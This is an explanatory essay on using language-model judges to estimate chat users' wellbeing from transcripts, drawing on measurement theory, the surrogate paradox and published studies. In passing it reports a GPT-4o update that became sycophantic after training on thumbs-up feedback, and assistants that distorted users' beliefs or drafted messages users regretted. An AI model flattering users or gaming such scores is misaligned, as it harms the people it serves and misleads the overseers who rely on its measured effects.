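# Judging from chat transcripts whether users' lives are improving

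## What the idea is and why it is attractive

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer people's messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a language model, a system that has learned to produce text from a very large number of examples. People use assistants for code, homework and cover letters, and some also talk to them about a divorce or a bad month. The companies behind the assistants generally store these conversations. A transcript is the stored text of one or more of them.

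Developers want to know whether their assistants make people's lives better, and they already have chat transcripts. One proposal is to have a language model read the transcripts and estimate each user's offline outcomes, which are facts about their life away from the chat, such as whether they are depressed or lonely, how work is going, and whether they have friends around. If the estimates were right, a developer could track users' wellbeing without asking them any questions.

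### How it would work

The developer gathers one user's conversations over a period, say a month, and passes them to a model judge, a language model instructed to read a transcript and give it a score or label. The user's transcript score for the month might be an estimated result on a depression questionnaire, or a rating from 1 to 10 for how the person's work is going. The developer repeats this each month and averages the scores over many thousands of users. Random errors about individual users tend to cancel out in the average, but an error that runs the same way for everyone remains, however many users there are. To compare two versions of the assistant, the developer runs an A/B test, giving each version to a random group of users and checking which group's scores rise more.

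*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from a largely Google team, argues for much of this. Psychologists have developed questionnaires for loneliness, depression and life satisfaction over decades, and the paper discusses "computationalizing" them, so that a model estimates these things from a person's language. The paper also explains why repeated measurement matters. Someone who brings up signs of poor mental health ten times in one conversation may just be curious about the subject, but the same ten remarks spread over ten weekly conversations look more worrying, though the amount of text is about the same. The paper cautions that, without proper validation, such models give only weak approximations that hold in particular contexts.

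The closest system a developer has publicly described seems to be one for measuring learning. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a suite in which automatic classifiers find "learning moments" in de-identified chats, graders score each one, and further graders follow the same learner over time for qualities such as persistence. Students also take standardized tests before, during and after the period, and schools can add exam results. OpenAI and its partners are studying the suite with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. Much of the studying happens inside the chat, so learning is probably easier to judge from transcripts than something like a marriage, which happens almost entirely elsewhere.

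A model judge can also score the assistant's conduct rather than how the user's life is going. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues had a judge rate how ten models behaved in 48,540 simulated conversations. A high score means that a model behaved in ways experts regard as good for people. It doesn't show that anyone's life improved, because the simulated conversations had no real users.

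### What developers measure now

The usual measurements are quick and easy to collect. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists those the company checks when it tests a new model on a small group of users: thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of usage.

A thumbs-up records how an answer struck someone who had just read it. Advice to quit a job, for example, can feel wonderful on the day. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude* reports on an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations, in which Anthropic's researchers looked for exchanges that could weaken users' control over their own decisions. Users at first rated those conversations positively. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that novelty also distorts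 early ratings. In its example, people found a tool more useful after they had got used to it than when it was new, so a first-week rating can be too low as well as too high. Asking users to choose between two answers has the same limit, since they pick the one that reads better before acting on either.

Time spent is even harder to interpret. A long session can mean that someone is absorbed, stuck, or putting off sleep. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) asks researchers to distinguish what people do from what they would want on reflection, because otherwise they will mistake engagement for welfare. Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026), a study of about 2,000 Claude users, found that their wellbeing tended to be more closely linked to how they approached AI than to how much they used it.

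OpenAI conceded the general point in August 2025, after an update to its GPT-4o model had made ChatGPT too agreeable. It wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was "improving how we measure real-world usefulness over the long term", but did not say how. The company said it cares less about time and clicks than about whether people get done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. But it also tracks whether users come back daily, weekly or monthly, on the theory that people return to what is useful, although they may also return out of habit.

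The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a post that PC Gamer's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says some folk are using AI* quotes at length and with some scorn. He wrote that he would be proud if people's life satisfaction were rising over years, and that he thought OpenAI had a good chance of finding out, partly because the product can talk to users about how their goals are going. The copy in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025) shows that he marked the post as his current thinking and not yet an official position. For business customers, the company has since settled on a more tangible measure. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) tells finance chiefs to measure "work accomplished" instead of the number of active users. This is a sensible measure for a firm, but it has little to do with whether the firm's employees are lonely.

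Altman's suggestion amounts to asking people, which is the obvious alternative to reading transcripts. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, the blogger amandango proposed having users rate their own wellbeing after each chat and publishing the results by product. The blogger acknowledges that following people for years would come closest to measuring what matters, but because that is hard to do, proposes a question after each chat, which is easy and should track what matters reasonably well.

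People stop answering questionnaires when they are asked repeatedly. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence on this. Across eight remote health studies with more than 100,000 participants, the median participant stayed for 5.5 days. People with worse depression at the start tend to drop out early, and people who are not improving stop responding sooner than those who are, so the remaining answers make the group look healthier than it is. Reading transcripts adds no work for users and yields an estimate whenever they chat. This is the strongest practical reason for wanting the method to work, although users who stop chatting also disappear from the transcripts.

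YouTube already uses predictions to fill in missing survey answers. It says its recommendation system first relied on clicks. In 2012 it added watch time, after finding that a click did not mean anyone had watched the video, and it later added surveys that ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. Because most viewers skip most surveys, the company trained a model to predict how everyone would have answered, and it checks the predictions against real answers kept out of the training. Scoring transcripts is much like this, with two important differences. YouTube predicts an opinion about a video the person has just seen, and it has a steady supply of real answers to compare with. A better measurement also doesn't necessarily change what a company does. The Mozilla Foundation says evidence suggests that YouTube still puts engagement ahead of people's wellbeing.

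### Level, change and cause

"Users are doing well" can mean that they are in a good state now, that they are in a better state than before, or that the assistant caused the improvement. These are claims about level, change and cause, and a transcript can be good evidence for one of them and nearly worthless for another.

Ruth, an invented user, has lost her job as a bookkeeper. In early March she pastes in her CV, asks the assistant to tidy it, and adds that she has been awake since four again. Over the next six weeks she returns for cover letters and interview practice. In late April she asks how to request a later start date from a new employer. She never mentions sleep again, and she does not come back after that conversation.

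Almost everything Ruth writes is practical, which is fairly typical of users. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

As evidence of Ruth's level of wellbeing in March, the transcript shows that she has no job and has slept badly more than once. It doesn't show whether she slept badly because of worry, a baby, a loud neighbour or something else, and it contains nothing about her appetite or whether she still enjoys seeing friends. A judge instructed to produce a depression score will still produce one, but it has to fill the gaps with what is typical of people who are out of work. The score might be about right on average for a thousand people like Ruth but quite wrong for her.

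Ruth's question about the start date is good evidence that she now has an offer. She says nothing about her sleep, and Mitchell and colleagues caution that a user who does not voice a problem may still have it. She may sleep well now, or she may still be awake at four and have seen no reason to bring it up. We also don't know what happened after her last message. She may be busy at the new job, the offer may have fallen through, or she may have switched to another assistant.

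Cause is the hardest thing to judge from a transcript. Suppose Ruth had written that the new CV got her the interview. That would be some evidence, but only her opinion of what would have happened without the CV, and the transcript records only what happened with the assistant. A friend might have fixed the CV just as well. Measuring the assistant's effect requires comparing people who are alike except for the assistant. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) illustrates this with a four-week chatbot study in which people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Since the researchers had not assigned the amount of use, the heavier use may have done harm, or people who were already struggling may have turned to the chatbot more. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either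 one day or fourteen. The people with the longer break were less lonely afterwards.

An A/B test uses the same logic to make the two groups of people alike. But a difference in their transcript scores doesn't show that the new version of the assistant changed their lives, because the two versions may lead people to mention different things. If Ruth finds the new version easier to talk to, she may tell it about her sleep every week, and her score will fall even though her sleep hasn't changed.

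### The questionnaire and the statistics

Researchers test a judge by comparing its scores with an outside measurement. For depression, that is most often the PHQ-9, a questionnaire in which people report how often nine problems have bothered them over the past two weeks, including low mood, loss of interest, tiredness, poor sleep and thoughts of suicide. Each item scores from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 27, and 10 or more is the usual threshold for further evaluation. Ruth's remark about waking at four bears directly only on the sleep item, which is worth at most 3 points, so the judge's score for the other 24 is a guess.

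Tieleman and colleagues at Slingshot AI trained a model to estimate PHQ-9 totals from users' first week of conversation with Ash, the company's mental health chatbot. They tested the model on 422 users whose data was not used in training, and reported the three statistics that most such studies use.

The correlation, written r, shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relation and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation between the model's estimates and the questionnaire scores was 0.67. Its square, 0.45, is the share of the variation in questionnaire scores that a straight line through the model's estimates accounts for. A constant error does not change r, so a judge that added six points to everyone's score would have the same r.

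The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction, and it does reflect a constant error. Here it was 3.98 points. Whether that is small depends on how much people's scores vary. Judging by the spread of scores in this group, guessing the group's average for everyone would have given an MAE of about five. The model did better than that, but by less than the correlation might suggest.

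The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen user who scored 10 or more on the questionnaire than to a randomly chosen user who scored less. The model's AUC was 0.88, where 0.50 is random guessing and 1 means it ranked every such pair correctly.

These figures are respectable, but they all concern how depressed users were at a single point in time. Each user filled in the PHQ-9 once, before the first conversation, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person in March and in May. A judge could rank different users well and still fail to detect that Ruth had gone from 14 to 9. Her transcripts would also contain less evidence, since she came for help with her CV, while people often describe their mood and sleep to a mental health chatbot unprompted. A further question, which psychologists call construct validity,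 is whether a score measures depression or something that tends to go with it.

### Measuring with the score and training on it

A developer can use a transcript score to evaluate the assistant or to train it, and the two uses carry different risks. In evaluation, people look at the score after the fact to compare versions of the assistant or to notice that users seem to be getting worse. In training, the score serves as a reward that shapes the assistant itself. As OpenAI describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. This training favours whatever raises the score, which might include helping Ruth sleep but also using a breezy tone that discourages her from mentioning sleep.

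A score meant for evaluating models can easily end up being used to optimise them. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data both as a reward in training GPT-4o and as a measure in the A/B test before release, and the result was the over-agreeable update of April 2025. Mitchell and colleagues want measurements of users' language to serve as both evaluation targets and reward feedback. OpenAI likewise describes its learning suite as a way to improve models as well as measure their effects. Even a developer that never trains on the score may build twenty candidate versions and release the one with the highest average, which favours a version whose users sound better without being better off.

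## What a valid inference would have to show

Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so users who sound better may not be better off. A developer can count a user's messages but has to infer the user's mood or loneliness from indirect evidence. Psychologists call such a quality a construct, and since the 1950s they have worked out what evidence is needed to show that a test measures the construct it is named after.

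### Construct validity

The simplest way to check a test is to compare its scores with a criterion, an outside measurement of what matters. An employer can give job applicants a test with wooden blocks and see later whether the high scorers do better work. If they do, the employer doesn't need to know what the test measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with the harder case, in which no available criterion fully captures the quality the tester wants to measure.

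Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. That figure needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if a psychologist claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. The psychologist then needs other evidence, for example that patients with anxiety disorders score higher than other people and that the scores have almost nothing to do with students' career aims. The claim depends on how well many such results fit a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl call this theory a nomological network, a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe.

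A similar challenge applies to the correlation that Tieleman and colleagues found between their model's estimates and PHQ-9 scores. The correlation alone can't show whether the model detected depression or instead detected physical illness, money trouble or a habit of complaining, all of which probably go with higher scores.

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, adds that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test. So a transcript score might be valid for identifying which users are depressed but not for deciding which version of an assistant makes people less depressed. Messick also describes two ways a score can go wrong. It can cover too little of what it is meant to measure, as when Ruth's chats about her CV touch on only one of the nine symptoms of depression. Or it can vary with something else, as when poor readers who know the subject get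 low marks on an exam because its wording is difficult. A judge that gave people low wellbeing scores because they write short, blunt messages would have the second fault.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied these ideas to computer systems. One of its examples is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software was meant to find the people with the greatest needs, but it predicted their future costs from records of their past costs. Black patients had often had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so they had cost less. Only 18% of the patients one such system chose were Black. The software could have predicted costs perfectly and still have chosen the wrong people. Chat transcripts, like cost records, are attractive because they already exist.

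### Which "better life" to measure

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies measurement theory to generative AI. Wallach and colleagues argue that researchers should start from a broad idea, narrow it to an explicit definition, and only then build an instrument such as a questionnaire or a set of instructions for a judge. AI researchers often skip the definition. A developer would skip it too by asking a judge to rate from 1 to 10 how well someone's life is going without first deciding what the rating should measure.

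A claim that someone's life is improving could be about life satisfaction (their own judgment of their life as a whole), mood (how they feel from day to day), functioning (whether they get to work, sleep and keep the house in order), relationships, or objective circumstances such as income and health. These often improve together, but they don't have to. Suppose Ruth's new job pays well but has a long commute. Her circumstances and functioning are better, because she has more money and a routine again, but she is irritable most evenings and has stopped seeing two of her friends. She might still say that her life as a whole is better than before. A person who leaves an unhappy marriage may be sadder and poorer for a year but glad of the decision throughout.

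A single wellbeing score has to give a weight to each of its parts, such as friendship and income. Choosing the weights is partly a value judgment, because no amount of data can show how much friendship should count relative to income. Cronbach and Meehl saw that how a concept is defined also affects what counts as evidence. If one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and another includes hidden hostility, a result that convinces the second that a test works may convince the first that it doesn't. Jacobs and Wallach point out that disputes about which formula to use are often disputes about values, and that the people affected can't easily join in when the argument is mathematical. It seems best for a developer to score the parts separately and publish the definitions, so that users can object to them.

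### Testing a transcript score

A developer should check that a score is stable before asking whether it is right. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of a New York teacher whose effectiveness a statistical model inferred from his pupils' test results. He scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, a change that reflects the model more than his teaching. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, distinguishes this kind of random error, a failure of reliability, from systematic error, a failure of validity. A judge that gives consistent scores can still make systematic errors.

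Content validity concerns whether the evidence covers the whole construct. A developer can check this without outside data, for example by counting how many transcripts contain anything about each of the nine items of the PHQ-9. Many transcripts will probably contain nothing about most of the items, and the judge should then report that it has no evidence.

Convergent validity is agreement with other measurements of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach add that those other measurements must themselves have been validated. Otherwise the agreement can give "a false sense of security", because the measurements may share a fault. For example, two programs that treat arrests as a record of crimes will agree with each other no matter how the police decide whom to arrest.

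A score can also fail by correlating too closely with measures of something else, which is a failure of discriminant validity. To test for this, Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits, each by several methods, and comparing all the correlations. They reanalyse a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and also took a word-association test of the same traits. Classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with the word-association measure of courtesy. The ratings depended far more on the method than on the trait, probably because classmates rated both traits from a general impression of each child.

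The same could easily happen with a model judge. To find out, a developer could have it score depression, loneliness and satisfaction with work from transcripts, and give the same users a questionnaire on each. The transcript score for depression should correlate more strongly with the depression questionnaire than with the transcript score for loneliness. If it doesn't, the judge may be basing all three scores on how gloomy the text is.

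Predictive validity is how well a score predicts outcomes that lie outside the construct but should be related to it. A good depression score should help predict who takes sick leave or who is still in the same job six months later. The developer has to learn these outcomes from a source other than the chats, because later transcripts would cover only the people who kept chatting and mentioned them.

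Even after an instrument passes such tests, Wallach and colleagues hold that researchers must examine its validity again whenever they use it in a new context. Passing among users of a mental health chatbot is fairly weak evidence that the instrument is valid for people like Ruth.

Messick also treats the consequences of using a score as evidence about its validity, but holds that harm counts against the score only when bad measurement causes it. Suppose people who write in a second language get lower wellbeing scores, and the developer withdraws a feature they use a lot because it seems to be making them unhappy. If the scores are low because the judge has trouble with their phrasing, the harm counts against the score. If these users really are less happy, the measurement may be fine, and whether to withdraw the feature is a question of policy.

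### What produces a transcript

These tests mostly compare one user with another. Comparing two versions of an assistant raises an extra difficulty, which a simple model makes clear:

transcript = f(life, topic, disclosure, assistant) + chance

Here "life" is how things are going for the user away from the chat, "topic" is what they came to talk about, "disclosure" is their willingness to mention personal matters, and "assistant" is how the assistant behaves. The judge must infer "life" from the transcript alone, which is possible if the other three factors stay the same or if the developer can measure and adjust for them.

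Changing the assistant can also change what users disclose and which topics they bring up. Users may disclose more if they find the new version easier to talk to. A version that is better with spreadsheets may attract more work questions, and people rarely mention their marriages in those conversations. The transcript also includes the assistant's replies, so a judge may take "that sounds exhausting" as a sign that the user is exhausted. Removing the assistant's replies before scoring would help with this last problem but not with the others.

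A psychological test score can change without a change in the trait it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl mention that scores on projective tests, in which people respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots, can differ with the examiner. They also discuss coaching, which can raise a pupil's test score either by improving how the pupil thinks in school or by improving only test-taking. The rise is genuine in the first case, but in the second the test is a poor measure of thinking. In an A/B test of an assistant, the assistant is both the treatment and the examiner, so a higher score could mean that users' lives have improved or only that their chats have changed.

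An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A judge reads the transcripts of 1,000 users for each of three versions of an assistant and flags everyone who mentions sleeping badly. The judge makes no mistakes, and no user lies. The warmer version gets users to say more about themselves but doesn't improve their sleep. The brisker version discourages personal remarks by sticking to the task, and it keeps some users up late by ending every answer with a proposal for more work.

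| | Current version | Warmer version | Brisker version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who sleep badly | 300 | 300 | 360 |
| Share of them who mention it | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Users the judge flags | 60 | 150 | 36 |
| Bad sleepers the judge misses | 240 | 150 | 324 |

The warmer version more than doubled the number of users flagged as sleeping badly, but the number who actually sleep badly didn't change. The brisker version cut the number flagged by 40% while raising the number who sleep badly by 20%. Adding more users wouldn't correct these errors, because the rate at which people mention sleeping badly differs between versions.

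### Surrogates and the surrogate paradox

Medical researchers have long experience with this kind of mistake. When an outcome is slow or expensive to observe, they often use a surrogate, an early or cheap measurement that stands in for it. For example, cancer researchers may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see who survives. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes the best-known failure. Irregular heartbeats are associated with a higher risk of cardiac death, and regulators approved a drug because it reduced them. Later trials found that the drug significantly increased that risk.

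Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. The brisker assistant is an example because it reduces complaints about sleep, which go with worse sleep, yet its users sleep worse than before.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a criterion for a surrogate that researchers can trust. Once they know a person's surrogate value, learning which treatment the person had should tell them nothing more about the outcome. In symbols, with Y for the outcome, S for the surrogate and W for the treatment:

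P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

The example fails this test. Among users who don't mention their sleep, 240 of 940 (about 26%) sleep badly with the current version, compared with 324 of 964 (about 34%) with the brisker version. Not mentioning sleep is therefore weaker evidence of sleeping well with the brisker version. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives conditions that together rule out the paradox. One is that, among people with the same surrogate value, those who had the treatment do at least as well as those who didn't. The brisker version meets every condition except this one.

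*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for combining several surrogates into one estimate of a treatment's effect. The method needs two datasets. The first records people's surrogates and eventual outcomes, but not who had the treatment. Researchers use it to calculate the surrogate index, which is the average outcome for people with given surrogate values and background characteristics. The second dataset comes from an experiment and includes the treatment and the surrogates, but not yet the outcomes. Researchers use the index to fill in the missing outcomes, then compare the treated and untreated groups.

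The result is correct if three assumptions hold. First, no hidden factor can influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the surrogates must meet the Prentice criterion. Third, the relation between surrogates and outcomes must be the same in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

Suppose the developer in the example builds its index from earlier users of the current version. A user who mentions bad sleep certainly has it, and a user who doesn't has a 25.5% chance of it. For the brisker version, the index predicts 36 bad sleepers among those who mention it and about 246 among the other 964, or 282 in all. That is 18 fewer than the current version's 300, but the true figure is 360. The developer couldn't discover the error from these data, because neither dataset records both which version people had and how they slept.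 Athey and colleagues prove more generally that, with data of this kind, the three assumptions together have no testable consequences.

The method can still work well. Athey and colleagues tried it on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where researchers had followed people for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points. An index built from the first six quarters of records on work, earnings and benefits gave an estimate of 6.1 points, but with only one quarter of records the estimate was 1.1. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested a similar approach on 200 A/B tests at Netflix. Conclusions from 14 days of data matched those from 63 days about 95% of the time, although using the shorter period missed between 21% and 35% of the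 changes that would have been approved using the longer one.

In both cases the surrogates included early values of the outcome itself. Someone's employment this year is part of their employment over nine years, and it also helps them get work later. A transcript score is closer to a symptom. Mentioning bad sleep doesn't cause it, and many people who sleep badly don't mention it. A change in the assistant can therefore affect users' sleep without changing the score, and the Prentice criterion will generally fail unless the score reveals almost everything about how people sleep. The nearest case in Athey and colleagues is a pair of exams that each measure a student's skill imperfectly. Using both gives less bias than using one, but some may remain. By the same reasoning, a developer would do better to combine transcripts with other evidence than to look for a cleverer way of reading them.

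*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from online platforms and universities, who largely agreed that reversals between short-run and long-run effects are rare. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month and lower after two years. The experts were mostly discussing early and late measurements of the same behaviour, so their experience may make transcript scores look more reliable than they are. They also concluded that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

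A developer without such an experiment can at least ask where a reversal might come from. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. One is whether the treatment might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate. For example, an assistant could take up evenings that people used to spend with friends, while the chats remained pleasant. Another is whether something else explains the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome. People with a cheerful temperament may write cheerful messages and also have good lives, in which case making the messages more cheerful would not improve their lives.

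VanderWeele's remaining question is whether the treatment changes the surrogate in one group of people while the surrogate affects the outcome in another. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities*, give a numerical example based on the heart drugs. The treatment raises the chance of a good surrogate reading by 62 percentage points on average, and a good reading raises the chance of a good outcome by 30 points. Yet the treatment lowers the chance of a good outcome by 5 points, because it improves readings in the 70% of people whose outcomes hardly depend on them and worsens readings in the 30% whose outcomes depend on them almost entirely. An assistant could produce the same pattern if it made conversations more cheerful for people who were already doing well and slightly discouraged those who were struggling.

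### Agreement between readers is not agreement with a life

A common way to check a model judge is to have people score the same transcripts and compare the results. Agreement can show that the judge understands the text about as well as people do, but it provides no evidence about the user's life beyond what is in the text.

Campbell and Fiske explain why. They describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure a trait by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible. A psychiatrist and a language model reading the same transcript are using very similar methods, and both lack whatever the user left out. If ten psychiatrists read the transcripts from the brisker assistant, they might agree with the judge about every one of the 36 people who mention bad sleep, but they would all miss the same 324 who don't.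 In Ruth's case, several readers might independently conclude from her silence in April that she was sleeping well again, but their agreement would add little evidence because they would all be guessing from the same silence.

A questionnaire is much better than a second reader because it includes questions about Ruth's appetite and interest in things, which she might not have brought up herself. But the questionnaire and the chat both depend on how she describes herself. If she plays down her troubles in both, they will agree, and both will make her life look better than it is. Her payroll records, a clinical interview or a friend's account would be less likely to share that error, though each covers only part of her life.

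The criterion can be wrong too. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. That observation may be no better evidence than the test the rating is supposed to check. They also point out that a measurement can become more trustworthy than its criterion. People first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot to the touch. They came to trust thermometers more than touch because the readings were more regular, with samples of the same material melting at nearly the same temperature each time, and because a theory of heat eventually explained the readings. A transcript score could likewise become more trustworthy than the questionnaire, but only if it fit other facts about people's lives better than the questionnaire does, and someone would have to collect those facts outside the chat.

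## Studies that read only the transcripts

Several research teams have used language models to read very large numbers of conversations without asking the users anything. Most of this work describes what users talk about and how the assistant responds. Some of it also looks for signs that the conversations helped or harmed users, and gives a fair idea of how much transcripts alone can reveal about a person's life.

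### Potential and actual harm

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1.5 million Claude conversations to measure how often an assistant leaves people less in control of their own lives. It defines a situation as disempowering to the extent that a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions go against their values. In the paper's example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about it, or draft a public comment that misstates their view.

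A reader of the transcript usually can't tell whether any of this has happened, because people rarely state their values when they ask for help with a task such as writing a letter. Sharma and colleagues therefore mainly rated the potential for harm, meaning whether a conversation could have had such an effect. They compare this potential to a doctor's power over patients. A doctor controls prescriptions and shapes what patients understand about their own health, and so could disempower them, but this doesn't happen if the doctor does what the patient would consider best.

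The conversations came from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out those with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, to take over their moral judgments, and to take over their decisions and actions. For beliefs, examples ranged from letting a wrong statistic pass (mild) to confirming a delusion about a government plot (severe). The model also rated conditions that might make harm more likely, such as a strong attachment to the assistant or a crisis in the user's life. Finally, it wrote short descriptions of what happened in the conversations, and Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis tool, grouped similar descriptions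 and summarised each group for the researchers.

Severe potential for harm was rare. The most common kind, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

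The judge counted harm as actual only if the text contained a marker of it. For actions and moral judgments, the main marker was regret or resentment. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that the assistant drafted, then wrote that "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition. For beliefs, the marker was that the user had adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship, filing documents or confronting supposed conspirators. The judge found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720) and of actions in 0.018% (roughly 270). It found no actual distortion of moral judgments.

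Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably a lower bound. A user who regrets following the assistant's advice may never say so, and the method misses regret expressed in a later conversation. Other users don't realise anything went wrong. Most of those who had acted on apparently false beliefs still held them, and users tended to give above-average ratings to conversations with potential for harm. The screening model also discarded slightly more than a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

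These are good reasons to expect missed cases, but the count may also include false alarms, and with events this rare, even a low rate of false alarms makes a large difference. The researchers grouped about 13,000 conversations with moderate or severe potential for taking over people's actions. If the judge had wrongly flagged regret in 2% of them, that would produce about 260 cases, nearly the whole total. Distorted beliefs are also hard to identify, because the judge has to decide what is true from one side of the story. Someone who writes that a former partner is tracking them may be deluded or right, and the transcript could look much the same either way.

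The main check on the severity ratings is fairly lenient. More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human reader's, but the scale has only four levels, so a classifier that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers make mistakes and that the method gives a broad picture, not precise rates. They also found that harm was more common where users seemed vulnerable or attached to the assistant. This is plausible, but the same model rated harm, vulnerability and attachment from the same text, so a dramatic writing style could have raised all three ratings.

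The study is strongest as evidence that such cases exist. A person who writes that they sent the message and regretted it at once is reporting an event outside the chat, and there is little reason to doubt most such reports. The study is much weaker as an estimate of how common the experience is, because the count depends on how often people come back and mention it.

### Moods and loneliness

Users state regret outright, but researchers who want to know how people feel often have to rely on less direct signs, such as tone. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million conversations from April 2025 and found 131,484 (2.9%) in which people had come for emotional or psychological reasons, such as relationship advice, coaching, counselling or company.

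The researchers then had a model rate the user's tone on a five-point scale, from very negative to very positive, in conversations with at least six user messages, excluding role-play. They compared the first three messages with the last three. On average, users sounded slightly more positive at the end. The most common result was no change, and large swings in either direction were uncommon.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) includes the model's instructions, which are to ignore the subject and rate only the feeling that the user expresses. One example in the instructions is "I feel such peace thinking about death", which the model should rate as positive. This measures tone consistently, but it would be badly wrong as a measure of how someone is doing. Anthropic doesn't use it that way, and says that it studied expressed language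 and not emotional states, and that it can't claim the shifts represent lasting benefits.

A conversation may end more positively for reasons other than the assistant's help. Anthropic points out that people may present a problem in their first messages and then discuss it in more neutral words. People also tend to look for support when they feel especially bad, so some would have calmed down in the same half hour without a chatbot. A user who finds the assistant useless may also leave before the sixth message, which excludes the conversation from the analysis.

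Anthropic calls the absence of clear negative spirals reassuring. That seems fair for the worry that someone will feel worse as a conversation goes on, but not for slower harm such as losing touch with friends. The company did not follow individual users, and it says it has not yet studied whether these conversations lead to emotional dependency.

Loneliness is harder to detect than tone because it depends on what a person's relationships are like and whether they find them sufficient. In *If Eleanor Rigby Had Met ChatGPT*, de Wynter (2024) looked for loneliness in 79,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with the models behind ChatGPT. Standard loneliness scales need someone to answer the questions, so de Wynter had GPT-4o label the conversations using categories that other researchers had developed for Reddit posts. Excluding ordinary tasks such as coding and writing,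 GPT-4o labelled 8% of the conversations as lonely.

A label like this describes what someone wrote, so a lonely person who only asks for a recipe won't get it, and someone with plenty of friends might get it for a gloomy question about dating. This matters more for studying whether ChatGPT makes anyone less lonely than for studying how it responds to people who sound lonely.

The evidence on the second question is thin. The lonely conversations averaged 12 turns, compared with 5 in the whole sample, and de Wynter takes this as suggesting, but not proving, that ChatGPT relieves some aspects of loneliness. But lonely conversations with violent, harmful or sexual content, many of them confrontational, ran even longer. De Wynter suggests here that ChatGPT helps only users who are receptive. If long conversations can accompany either success or failure, length is a poor guide to whether ChatGPT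 helped.

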